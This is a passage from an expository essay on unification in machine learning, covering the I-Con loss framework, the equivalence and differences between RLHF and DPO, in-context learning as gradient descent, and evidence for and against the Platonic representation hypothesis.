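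Fishman and Hancox-Li accept with little reservation that unification benefits researchers by giving them a shared set of tools. A researcher in computer vision can now read a paper on language and borrow its techniques. They compare transformers to what historians of science call trading zones, where people from different fields cooperate by using common tools without having to agree on a theory. Researchers would have this benefit even if the networks they built had no mechanisms in common.

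### What convergence can cost

They weigh that benefit against several risks. Path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to pursue, has the most direct evidence. Researchers have software, experience and published results for neural networks, and anyone who tries a different approach starts without them. An approach may therefore dominate without being the best available. Zhuang Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that convolutional networks became competitive with transformers on large image datasets once they adopted some of the same engineering improvements. Part of the transformer's lead in vision had evidently come from those improvements rather than from attention.

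Another risk is that scientists will use a narrower range of methods. They trust a result more when different methods lead to it. Suppose two methods each give a wrong answer one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on the same question one time in a hundred. If their errors always come from a shared weakness, both are wrong one time in ten, and their agreement adds no evidence. As other sciences come to rely on the same few kinds of model, this check becomes weaker. Scientists may also be tempted to leave out specialists, since a model that seems to work in every field appears not to need their advice on which data to use or which outputs look wrong.

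Fishman and Hancox-Li also expect unified models to be more opaque, at least at first. Features that people design by hand, such as a patient's age or the number of words in a sentence, are easy to interpret, but a network that learns directly from raw data doesn't use them. Models that handle text, images and sound together also combine information in ways that their designers don't fully understand. But how opaque these models are will also depend on research. If many systems have the same architecture, a method for examining one may work on others, which could outweigh the added complexity.

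Later evidence can address some of these judgements better than others. Experiments that disable or replace parts of a network can show where a model lies between "one model" and "many models". Comparing networks that different groups trained separately can show whether the networks tend towards the same solutions, which would be evidence about their inductive biases even without a full theory. Whether unified models are more opaque depends partly on how well interpretability tools work and how easily they transfer, and researchers can measure both.

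Path dependence is harder to assess, because we would need to know what other methods could do with the same investment. State-space models, which carry information along a sequence in a running state of fixed size, offer only a limited comparison because they are still neural networks and benefit from most of the same tools. Experiments also can't settle how to weigh having fewer models against having more complex ones, or whether a predictive model can be true, because these are questions about what we want from unification.

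### Three questions to ask of a unification

The cases from physics and psychology suggest three questions to ask whenever someone proposes to unify learning methods or the models that they produce.

One test of a unification is whether it reduces the number of independent facts. In electroweak theory, deriving the strength of the Z boson's interactions from the electric charge e and the mixing angle θ does this, but rewriting the coupling constants g and g′ as e and θ does not. In machine learning, an equation that covers two training methods should let someone who has measured one method predict something about the other. Writing both methods as one equation is not enough if each still needs its own setting that can't be derived from the other's.

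Kitcher's demand for stringency is that a unification must rule something out. The cue rule meets this demand because measurements of each sense alone determine what people should do when they use both. A general equation may not meet it if researchers can freely choose one of its terms for each case.

A shared equation or matching behaviour isn't enough to show that the same parts are responsible for two tasks. The cue rule fits both brains and committees, and two incompatible arrangements of neurons can produce the same weights. To find out, researchers have to intervene on a part that is active in both tasks, for example by activation patching. They can do this far more easily in an artificial network than in a brain, because they can record every unit and repeat the same input as often as they like.

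## One equation for many training methods

Researchers often prove that two training methods are the same method written in different ways. Such a proof could make AI systems easier to understand, because what people know about one method would also apply to the other. But the proofs depend on assumptions, and the methods can behave differently when those assumptions fail.

### A periodic table of losses

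Many methods turn data, such as photographs, into *representations*, lists of numbers that place similar items near each other. Clustering sorts items into groups. Dimension reduction shortens long lists of numbers while keeping neighbours close together. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image, and supervised learning uses labels that people have supplied. Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025), in *I-Con*, derive more than 23 such methods from a single loss:

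L = the average over i of Σⱼ p(j | i) log [ p(j | i) / q(j | i) ]

The distributions p and q both give the probability of picking point j as a neighbour of data point i. The training signal determines p, and the representation that the method is learning determines q. The sum over j is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when p and q match and positive otherwise. Training usually keeps p fixed and changes q to match it.

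Stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), a way of drawing complicated data on a flat map, follows almost by definition. If xᵢ is a data point and φᵢ is its position on the map, then

p(j | i) ∝ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) and q(j | i) ∝ exp(−‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖²)

Both probabilities fall with distance, so minimising L moves points around the map until neighbours in the data are also neighbours there.

In the contrastive method SimCLR, p is 1 if j is an altered copy of image i, such as a crop, and 0 otherwise. The learned distribution is q(j | i) ∝ exp(fᵢ · fⱼ / τ), where f is the network's output and τ sets how strongly q favours the closest match. Only the copy's term in the sum is nonzero, so the loss is −log q(copy | i), the standard contrastive loss. The loss is 0.36 if q gives the copy a probability of 0.7, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. Replacing the copies with class labels gives the usual loss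 for training a classifier.

Some of the other methods fit less neatly. Principal component analysis, an old form of dimension reduction, appears only in the limit as q becomes infinitely wide. The clustering method k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, needs two adjustments. The learned distribution has to come first in the divergence, and the order matters: if one distribution splits 50–50 and the other 90–10, the KL divergence is 0.51 one way round and 0.37 the other. Even then, the result is not quite the k-means loss:

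Σᵢ KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ) = (k-means loss) / 2σ² − Σᵢ H(qᵢ) + a constant

Here H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Getting k-means itself requires adding an entropy penalty to the I-Con loss.

Alshammari and colleagues arrange the methods in a table, with choices of p along one side and choices of q along the other, and compare it to the periodic table. They fill an empty cell with a new clustering method that takes p from contrastive learning and q from k-means. Contrastive learning treats every other image as a non-neighbour, even though some show the same kind of object, so they also adapt a technique called debiasing. It replaces p with (1 − α)p + α/N, which gives each of N candidate images a small chance of being a neighbour.

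The researchers tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, by matching the clusters to the classes as well as possible and counting the correct images. The paper reports a gain of 8 per cent over the previous best method, TEMI, but in its table of results the gain varies with the size of the network that supplies the image features. The new method scored 64.8 per cent against TEMI's 58.6 with a medium-sized network, and 57.8 against 56.8 with a small one. It scored 67.5 with a large network, but the table has no TEMI result for comparison. Debiasing and a related technique that widens each image's neighbourhood added only about two points to a simpler version of the method, so the simpler version already had most of the lead on the medium network.

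The framework does let researchers apply an improvement in one method to another. SNE became t-SNE when researchers replaced its bell curve with a distribution that falls off more slowly, and the same replacement in SimCLR raised accuracy on the image set CIFAR-10 from 77.8 to 91.0 per cent in one test. But the equation doesn't predict when a change will help. On CIFAR-100, in a test that classifies each image by its nearest neighbours, the slower-falling distribution lowered SimCLR's accuracy from 40.3 to 30.8 per cent. Debiasing raised it to 43.3 with α at 0.4 and lowered it to 29.8 with α at 0.6. Mendeleev could predict the density of a missing element from the elements around it, but a gap in the I-Con table gives only the formula for a new loss, not its accuracy.

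Alshammari and colleagues say that DINO, a method in which one network learns to match another, doesn't have the form I-Con requires, though the image features in their own experiments came from networks trained with DINO. But the framework excludes little until its user chooses both p and q. *Beyond I-Con* (2025) explores alternatives to the KL divergence, which makes the last fixed part of the equation adjustable too. In Kitcher's terms, the table as a whole is a loose pattern, though each entry in it is a stringent one.

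The methods also can't all share a mechanism. SNE has no network and moves points around a map directly, while SimCLR trains a deep network. Any parts that network develops for recognising a dog have no counterpart in SNE.

### Reinforcement learning as classification

A second equivalence is between two ways of training language models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which response people will prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses earn high rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

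The derivation starts with the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. It assumes that each response y to a prompt has a reward r(y), and that people prefer response a to response b with probability

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

RLHF looks for the *policy* π, meaning the language model's probabilities for its responses, that maximises

the average of r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

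The reference policy π_ref is the model before this stage of training. The second term penalises the new model for moving away from it, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second part depends on π, and it is best when π equals π*.

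Finding Z would require a sum over every possible response, so this formula is hard to use as it stands. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

r(y) = β log [ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ] + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels. The probability that people prefer a to b is therefore σ(β × [log-ratio of a − log-ratio of b]), where a response's log-ratio is log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)]. DPO replaces π* with the model being trained and minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to people's actual choices. This is ordinary classification, with two responses as input and the preferred one as the label.

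Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred response has a log-ratio of +0.5 and the rejected one has −0.5. Training has then multiplied the probability of the preferred response by about 1.65 and that of the rejected one by about 0.61. The difference between the log-ratios is 1, so the preference probability is σ(0.1 × 1) = 0.525 and the loss is −log 0.525 = 0.644. Before training, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.693. For a preference probability of 0.9, the difference would have to be about 22, which means multiplying the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by about 3.5 billion. In a long response, small shifts in the probability of each word can produce a change that large.

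Unlike I-Con, this equivalence leads to a prediction that could prove false. If the assumptions hold, RLHF and DPO should produce the same model from the same comparisons. The equivalence also reduces the number of independent facts, because anyone who knows β and the reference policy can calculate the differences in reward from the best policy's probabilities.

### Why the two methods still differ

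Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF on language models with up to 6 billion parameters. Most later evaluations favoured methods that train a reward model and then use it to rate new responses. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They proved that the two approaches have the same solution for any number of human comparisons, provided that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and that training finds the best solution. Information theory seems, if anything, to favour DPO, because a reward model can only lose information from the human comparisons, and the responses a language model generates for itself contain no new human judgements.

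Their experiments used the Pythia language models and a task of summarising online posts. In the two-stage version, the language model wrote 25 summaries for each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Both versions used DPO's loss, the same starting model and the same human comparisons, so they differed only in the pairs the model finally trained on. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage version won consistently. Another round of this training, with no new human data, improved a model that had already finished DPO.

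Swamy and colleagues then tried to rule out explanations for the gap. Running DPO for twice as long did not close it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the two-stage version, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier. The advantage also remained when they trained the reward model on a narrow set of summaries from one model, so it didn't depend on a wider range of training data.

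Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a rule for recognising a good summary may be much simpler than a procedure for writing one, and so take fewer examples to learn. RLHF learns the rule first and then searches only among policies that are best by some simple rule, while DPO searches among all policies. If this is right, the two-stage method's advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. To test this, they cut the summaries to two words, and the two-stage version gained about one percentage point at best. It gained nothing when they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a person's summary reappear in the same order. A reward model can predict that score only if it has learned what the person's summary says, which makes judging as hard as writing.

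Two methods can be equivalent on paper and still differ in difficulty. Swamy and colleagues point out that converting between two equivalent forms can be harder in one direction than the other. One can calculate a reward from a policy with a logarithm, but finding the best policy for a reward means solving a reinforcement learning problem. DPO's formula expresses the reward through the policy's probabilities for each successive word, so learning that reward amounts to learning the policy.

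Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this. They compared ordinary reward models, which calculate a score from a language model's internal activity, with the *implicit* reward models that DPO defines through a language model's probabilities. Both kinds started from the same language model and were trained with the same data and loss. One task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Computer scientists widely believe that finding such routes is much harder than checking them. The implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 per cent of the time, against 98.0 for the ordinary model, yet it couldn't generate a single correct route. A model can therefore learn to judge answers with DPO's formula without learning to generate correct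 ones.

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to the cues each model uses. An implicit reward model depends more on the exact words of a response, so training it to reward one answer may leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged or lower it. In tests with six language models, the ordinary reward models performed better when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, the implicit models did about as well or better.

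Swamy and colleagues' two tests don't show which of these explanations is right. One uses ROUGE-L, which rewards exact words, so relying on words should do little harm. The other uses two-word summaries, which leave little room for paraphrase. A better test would use a task in which judging is as hard as writing but the wording can vary freely.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that neither RLHF nor DPO is always better. With unlimited data, they reach the same result if the reward model can express people's true rewards and the policy can express the best behaviour. If only the policy can't, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, because it can find the best policy available. If only the reward model can't, DPO has the advantage because it doesn't rely on one. Shi and colleagues confirmed both patterns with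 a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 by freezing parts of either the policy or the reward model during training.

Limited data can also make the methods perform differently, even when both models are good enough. Shi and colleagues construct an example in which people's preferences depend on only k of d possible features. With n comparisons, the error of the best reward estimator they consider shrinks like k log d / n, while DPO's error can shrink no faster than d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are roughly 345/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. DPO does worse because its formula mixes the reward with the reference model's probabilities, which turns a simple pattern into a complicated one.

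Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more sweeping but less convincing criticism in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that the equivalence fails when the reference model strongly favours the response that people reject. Suppose that the preferred response's log-probability in that model is 15 lower than the rejected one's, the true difference in reward is 1, and β is 0.1. Training should then narrow the gap by 1/0.1 = 10, which leaves the preferred response 5 behind. DPO can thus lower its loss while the model still favours the rejected response. But the figure of 10 comes from RLHF's formula, and Yang and colleagues concede that RLHF's best policy makes the same choice. Both methods share this limit because each penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

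DPO and RLHF are therefore much more closely connected than most methods in the I-Con table, but the connection is between their ideal solutions. Razin and colleagues' results suggest that the networks use different cues even when almost everything about their training is the same. Swamy and colleagues propose using mechanistic interpretability to check whether reward models contain simpler circuits than policies do.

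### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one formula

Other researchers have tried to put all the later stages of a language model's training under one formula. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses and learns from their scores. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) writes the gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights, as a product of four parts:

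gradient = stability mask × (1 / reference probability) × advantage × ∇π

The mask switches off updates that might destabilise training, and the *advantage* measures how much better a response is than expected. Supervised fine-tuning sets the mask and the advantage to 1 and uses the model's current probability π as the reference. The product is then ∇π/π, which equals ∇log π, the usual gradient for making an example more probable. In reinforcement learning, the advantage depends on the score, so good responses become more probable and bad ones less so. The paper uses this formula to design a method that combines the two kinds of training.

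*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) has a similar formula, in which each method multiplies ∇log π by its own weight for every token (a word or piece of a word). Any method that makes some tokens more probable and others less probable fits this formula if the weights can be chosen freely. The formula helps researchers see what changes when they switch methods, but they still have to specify where the responses come from and how to score them. As the paper's title suggests, methods that share a formula can also have different effects inside the network.

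Occasionally an equality of this kind needs almost no assumptions. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a model learns to prefer human text to text it has written itself. Swamy and colleagues prove that a simple version of SPIN has the same average gradient as supervised fine-tuning. SPIN's additional term is the average of ∇log π over the model's own responses, which equals Σ π × (∇π/π) = ∇Σπ. This is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. On average, then, the model's own text contributes nothing to the update, so in this case the equation leaves one fewer independent fact to understand.

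### Learning from a prompt

The equivalences so far concern methods that change a model's weights. Language models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed, which researchers call *in-context learning*. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that the two kinds of learning are the same process, gradient descent, which reduces a loss step by step. They hypothesized that a transformer reading a prompt performs gradient descent on a small model inside its activations.

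They began with a proof about linear regression. Suppose that the prompt contains N pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) and then a new x, and that the task is to predict y with a rule of the form y = wx. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, where η sets the size of the step. The prediction for the new x is therefore

wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ x)

An attention layer can calculate the same sum. Attention compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position, and uses each result to weight the *value* from that earlier position. With x as the query, the xᵢ as the keys and the yᵢ as the values, the layer adds up each yᵢ multiplied by xᵢx. The layer's weights can supply the factor η/N.

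The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit y = 2x. With η = 0.2, one step of gradient descent gives w = 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, which predicts 3 for a new x of 3. Attention gives the same prediction, 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. The layer can also subtract its prediction for each example from that example's y, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. A second layer applied to these errors adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, which raises the prediction to 4.5. A second step of gradient descent also predicts 4.5, closer to the correct answer of 6.

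This proves that suitable weights exist, but only for simplified attention. The proof leaves out softmax, the function ordinary transformers use to make the comparisons between queries and keys positive and add up to 1. It also assumes that each xᵢ and yᵢ arrive together in one token, and it doesn't show that training would find these weights.

von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained transformers on random linear regression problems. A single layer of simplified attention ended up with the same loss as one step of gradient descent and nearly the same predictions, even on inputs of a different size from those in training. Its weights also matched the construction, once the researchers allowed for ways of rescaling them that leave the output unchanged. This is much better evidence than matching outputs, because it concerns the parts that do the calculation. Networks with more layers did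 better than plain gradient descent by also correcting for the shape of the loss. The researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in full transformers.

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) examines what training finds. Its central result, as *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises it, is that the best weights carry out one step of *preconditioned* gradient descent, which rescales each direction in the data before taking the step. This can reach the answer much faster if the data vary more in some directions than in others. So even in this simple setting, the algorithm depends on the data the network trained on.

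### From regression to language models

Language models are trained on text, not on a purpose-built series of regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, pointed out that earlier experiments had trained models explicitly to learn from prompts, and that the weights in the proofs have properties that real language models lack. They then compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a model trained on natural text. The two differed in how sensitive they were to the order of the examples and in how they changed the model's output probabilities. The sum in von Oswald and colleagues' construction is the same in any order, so it can't explain a model whose answers depend on the order. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) still described the extent to which pretrained transformers implement gradient descent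 as a matter of debate.

More recent work describes the effect of a prompt as a change in weights without assuming that the model makes that change. *Learning without training* (2025) proves that a transformer block reading a prompt gives the same output as a block without the prompt but with altered weights. The paper calls this update *implicit* because the hardware never calculates the altered weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to more realistic transformer blocks but leaves models trained on language to future work.

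A little algebra shows why such a description is available. Let b be the activity entering a layer with weights W when there is no prompt, and let a be the activity when there is one. Now add this to the weights:

ΔW = W(a − b)bᵀ / ‖b‖²

Then (W + ΔW)b = Wa, so the altered layer gives the same output without the prompt as the original layer gave with it. With single numbers, if W = 2, b = 1 and a = 3, then ΔW = 4 and both sides equal 6. A matching weight update exists for any a and any nonzero b, whether the prompt contains useful examples, misleading ones or random words. The identity alone therefore rules out nothing about what the model learns from a prompt. The update also depends on b, which includes the question being asked, so different questions after the same examples generally need different updates.

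Proofs that suitable weights exist have a similar weakness, because researchers can construct weights for many algorithms. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) contains a construction for gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting the next token. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) uses the same kind of proof to argue that transformers run belief propagation, an algorithm that calculates probabilities by passing messages between connected variables. Both constructions can be correct, so researchers have to examine trained networks to find out which algorithm they run.

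For linear regression, the claim about gradient descent does well on all three questions that arose from physics and psychology. It explains a puzzling ability in terms of a known algorithm, it predicts specific outputs and weights, and the trained weights match the prediction. The claim has no comparable support for language models, and Shen and colleagues' results count against its simplest form. Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be a special case of gradient descent. That would connect the theory to a mechanism that researchers have found in real language models, but induction heads copy from repeated sequences, which is a much narrower skill than learning a new task.

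By 2026 the discussion had moved from whether transformers use gradient descent to which algorithm a particular transformer uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) frames the question this way and describes research on whether transformers pick out the relevant inputs when there are only a few, or split the data into successively smaller groups when the examples come from a decision tree. It concludes that in-context learning is algorithmic but the training data shape the algorithm. Two transformers with the same architecture but different training data may therefore learn from their prompts in different ways.

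## Whether separately trained models represent the world alike

Two models that learn in different ways could still represent things alike. If networks from different laboratories develop similar representations, much of what a researcher learns about one should apply to the others.

### Comparing two sets of numbers

Researchers can compare two networks' representations by checking which inputs each network places close together. They can't directly compare the lists of numbers that make up the representations, because the seventeenth number in one network has no particular connection with the seventeenth in the other, and the lists often differ in length.

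One measure of how similarly two models represent the same items is the *mutual nearest-neighbour* score. Researchers give both models the same items and find the k items closest to each one in each model. Suppose k is 3, and a photograph's neighbours are a, b and c in one model and b, c and d in the other. Two of the three match, so the overlap is 2/3. The score is the average overlap across all items. Identical representations score 1, and unrelated ones score about k/(n − 1) for n items, which is roughly 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 items.

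*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) takes in every pair of items, however far apart they are. For each model, researchers subtract the average vector from every item's vector and make a table of the dot products between all pairs. If K is one model's table and L is the other's, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This equals 1 when the tables match apart from their overall scale.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose that two very simple models place six things along a line:

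Model A: dog 0, wolf 1, car 10, truck 11, oak 20, pine 21

Model B: dog 0, wolf 1, oak 10, pine 11, car 20, truck 21

Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the neighbour score with k = 1 is 1. CKA is only 0.25, because the vehicles lie between the animals and the trees in model A and beyond the trees in model B. Conversely, if both models place the animals far from the vehicles but order the animals differently, CKA can be close to 1 while few neighbours match.

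### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the best-known claim of convergence, proposes that networks with different objectives, trained on different kinds of data, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the events that produce both correspond to the real objects.

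Huh and colleagues suggested three reasons why models might come to represent the world alike. The more tasks models are trained on, the fewer representations work well for all of them, so the models have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which would keep a large network from settling on one of the many complicated ways to fit its data.

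They also proved that convergence happens in an idealised world. Consider a contrastive learner, which learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from those that don't. At its best, the dot product of two observations equals, up to a constant, their *pointwise mutual information*:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If a and b each turn up 10 per cent of the time, and together 4 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.04/0.01 = 4 and the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. If every event produced exactly one image and one caption, and no two events shared either, images and captions would have the same probabilities as the events behind them, so an image model and a language model would learn the same dot products. Real data don't meet this condition. A caption omits most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and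 colleagues give the second example themselves, and accept that models can converge only as far as their data share information.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those able to solve more of 19 test tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. They scored each pair of models by the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that were the same in both, taking the best score over all pairs of layers. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely, but the scores reached only 0.16. At that score, an average of 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours matched, compared with 0.1 of a neighbour by chance. They left open whether this was poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

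*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) used the neighbour score after CKA showed only a very weak trend, arguing that it may not matter exactly how similar two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, are in a model's representation. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the main evidence depend on the choice of measure, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out. The same paper notes that the scores depend on the test items as well as the models.

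### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can also score higher for reasons unrelated to convergence. Two unrelated sets of vectors have a CKA above zero, and it rises with the number of dimensions. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best pair is more likely to score well by chance.

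To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer went with the right images, and calculated the best score over all layers again. They repeated this many times and took as a threshold the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled versions exceeded. The corrected score is

(observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. A CKA of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 falls to 0.17, while a neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 only falls to 0.14. Without this correction CKA is a loose test in Kitcher's sense, because unrelated networks can pass it too.

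Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the neighbour score's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. The distances between neighbours did not match. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on which items are near each other.

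*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, a *minimum spanning tree* joins all the items using the set of links with the smallest total length. The score is the fraction of links that the two models' trees share. In the example of the six things, each tree has five links. Both trees join dog to wolf, car to truck and oak to pine, but the other two links differ, so the score is 3/5.

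On the same 204 pairs, the tree score rose with ability much as the neighbour score did, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.97. You and colleagues then gave less credit to a shared link if its length differed between the models. Under one fairly strict rule, a 10 per cent difference reduced a link's value to 0.39. That rule cut the neighbour score to 39 per cent of its original value and the tree score to 35 per cent. Stricter rules also flattened the scores' rise with ability. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things go together, locally and globally, and much less on how far apart things are.

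Their finding about distances is more convincing than their finding about global structure. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so the tree score must partly follow the neighbour score. In the six-item example, all three shared links join nearest neighbours, and the trees have no larger structure in common.

### Coarse or fine agreement

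A set of 1,024 items may also be too small to show fine detail. An item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of the set, and if it contains few cars, a car's neighbours may be any other cars or even unrelated things. In a larger collection, an image model might match a photograph of a car with cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with others about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far larger collections. For one pair of models, the score with k = 10 fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million.

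The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues always used the closest 1 per cent as neighbours. For pairs of models that handle the same kind of data, it also stayed stable as the collection grew, even with k fixed. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. If so, the "local" agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction is fairly coarse.

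Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend with ability levelled off in newer language models, perhaps partly because of poor captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with a recent vision model. On Wikipedia's short, noisy captions, the neighbour score had a correlation of 0.46 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.66 on detailed descriptions that people wrote for the purpose, and 0.59 after a language model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Clean captions therefore seem to matter more than long ones. The neighbour score did not correlate significantly with GSM8K, a mathematics test, so closeness to a vision model isn't a general sign of ability.

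*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) treats noise in captions as measurement error, which makes two things look less related than they are. Correcting for it changed which models ranked highest and how to interpret the trends with scale.

Herbst and colleagues also report scores that can be compared with Huh and colleagues' 0.16. On the same Wikipedia data, their image and language models scored 0.143, while two vision models scored 0.538 and two language models about 0.5. With better captions, image and language models scored above 0.3, higher than the image and text halves of CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text. Most of the agreement lay in about 100 of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions. Image and language models therefore have a good deal in common, though less than two models of the same kind. These tests also used sets of 1,024 items,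 so they don't answer the objection about fine detail.

Even close agreement between models would not show that they had converged on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings share structure but rejects the Platonic claim. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a sequence of events with a probability distribution. Neither the events nor the distribution is a representation, so it is unclear what it would mean for representations to converge on them.

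### Translating without paired examples

Stronger evidence comes from models that turn texts into vectors, or *embeddings*, for uses such as search. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a system that translates one model's embeddings into another's. Such translators are usually fitted to pairs of embeddings, made by running the same texts through both models, but vec2vec is trained without any pairs. It maps both models' embeddings into a common space and from there into either model's own space. It is trained so that an embedding translated into the other model's space and back returns to where it started, and so that the translated embeddings as a group resemble the other model's.

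In one test with 8,192 texts, the translated embedding was closest to the correct one 99 per cent of the time. Without translation, the correct text ranked about 4,169th on average, no better than chance. A standard method for matching two clouds of points did little better, with an average rank of about 2,774. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses only linear transformations.

Without pairs, the system can use only the shapes of the two clouds of embeddings. It could hardly identify individual texts if the clouds were similar only in their broad categories. The distances need not match beforehand, because the translation can stretch or rotate the space. But both models embed text, and Koepke and colleagues note that researchers have matched images with language this way only in restricted settings, such as image sets with 100 categories.

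### Family resemblances

Similarity also depends on architecture. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared 51 vision models: 20 ConvNeXts and 20 ResNets (both convolutional networks), 8 ResMLPs and 3 vision transformers. They used linear regression to predict one model's representations from another's and tested the predictions on new images. The predictions were much better when the two models shared an architecture.

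The gap between architectures narrowed among the best performers. The more accurate a model was, the more closely it matched the most accurate model in the set, a ConvNeXt, even if it had a different architecture. Yu and colleagues also measured *local intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of directions in which representations vary around a typical item. Models with lower values were more similar to each other and more accurate. But local intrinsic dimension can't explain the gap between architectures, because its average didn't differ systematically between them.

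*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among language models. On a measure based on correlations, pairs from the same family averaged 0.627 and pairs from different families averaged 0.480. On another measure the gap was much smaller, 0.677 against 0.639. Architecture may account for only part of the gap, because the set contained more models from some families than others, and families usually differ in training data as well as architecture.

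Some of the resemblance between current models may therefore come from their shared architecture rather than from the world they represent. This possibility matters little to someone who studies only transformers, since findings about one would carry over to another either way. But it weakens the case for the Platonic hypothesis and gives reason to doubt that the findings would apply to other architectures.

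### When hard tasks force networks to match

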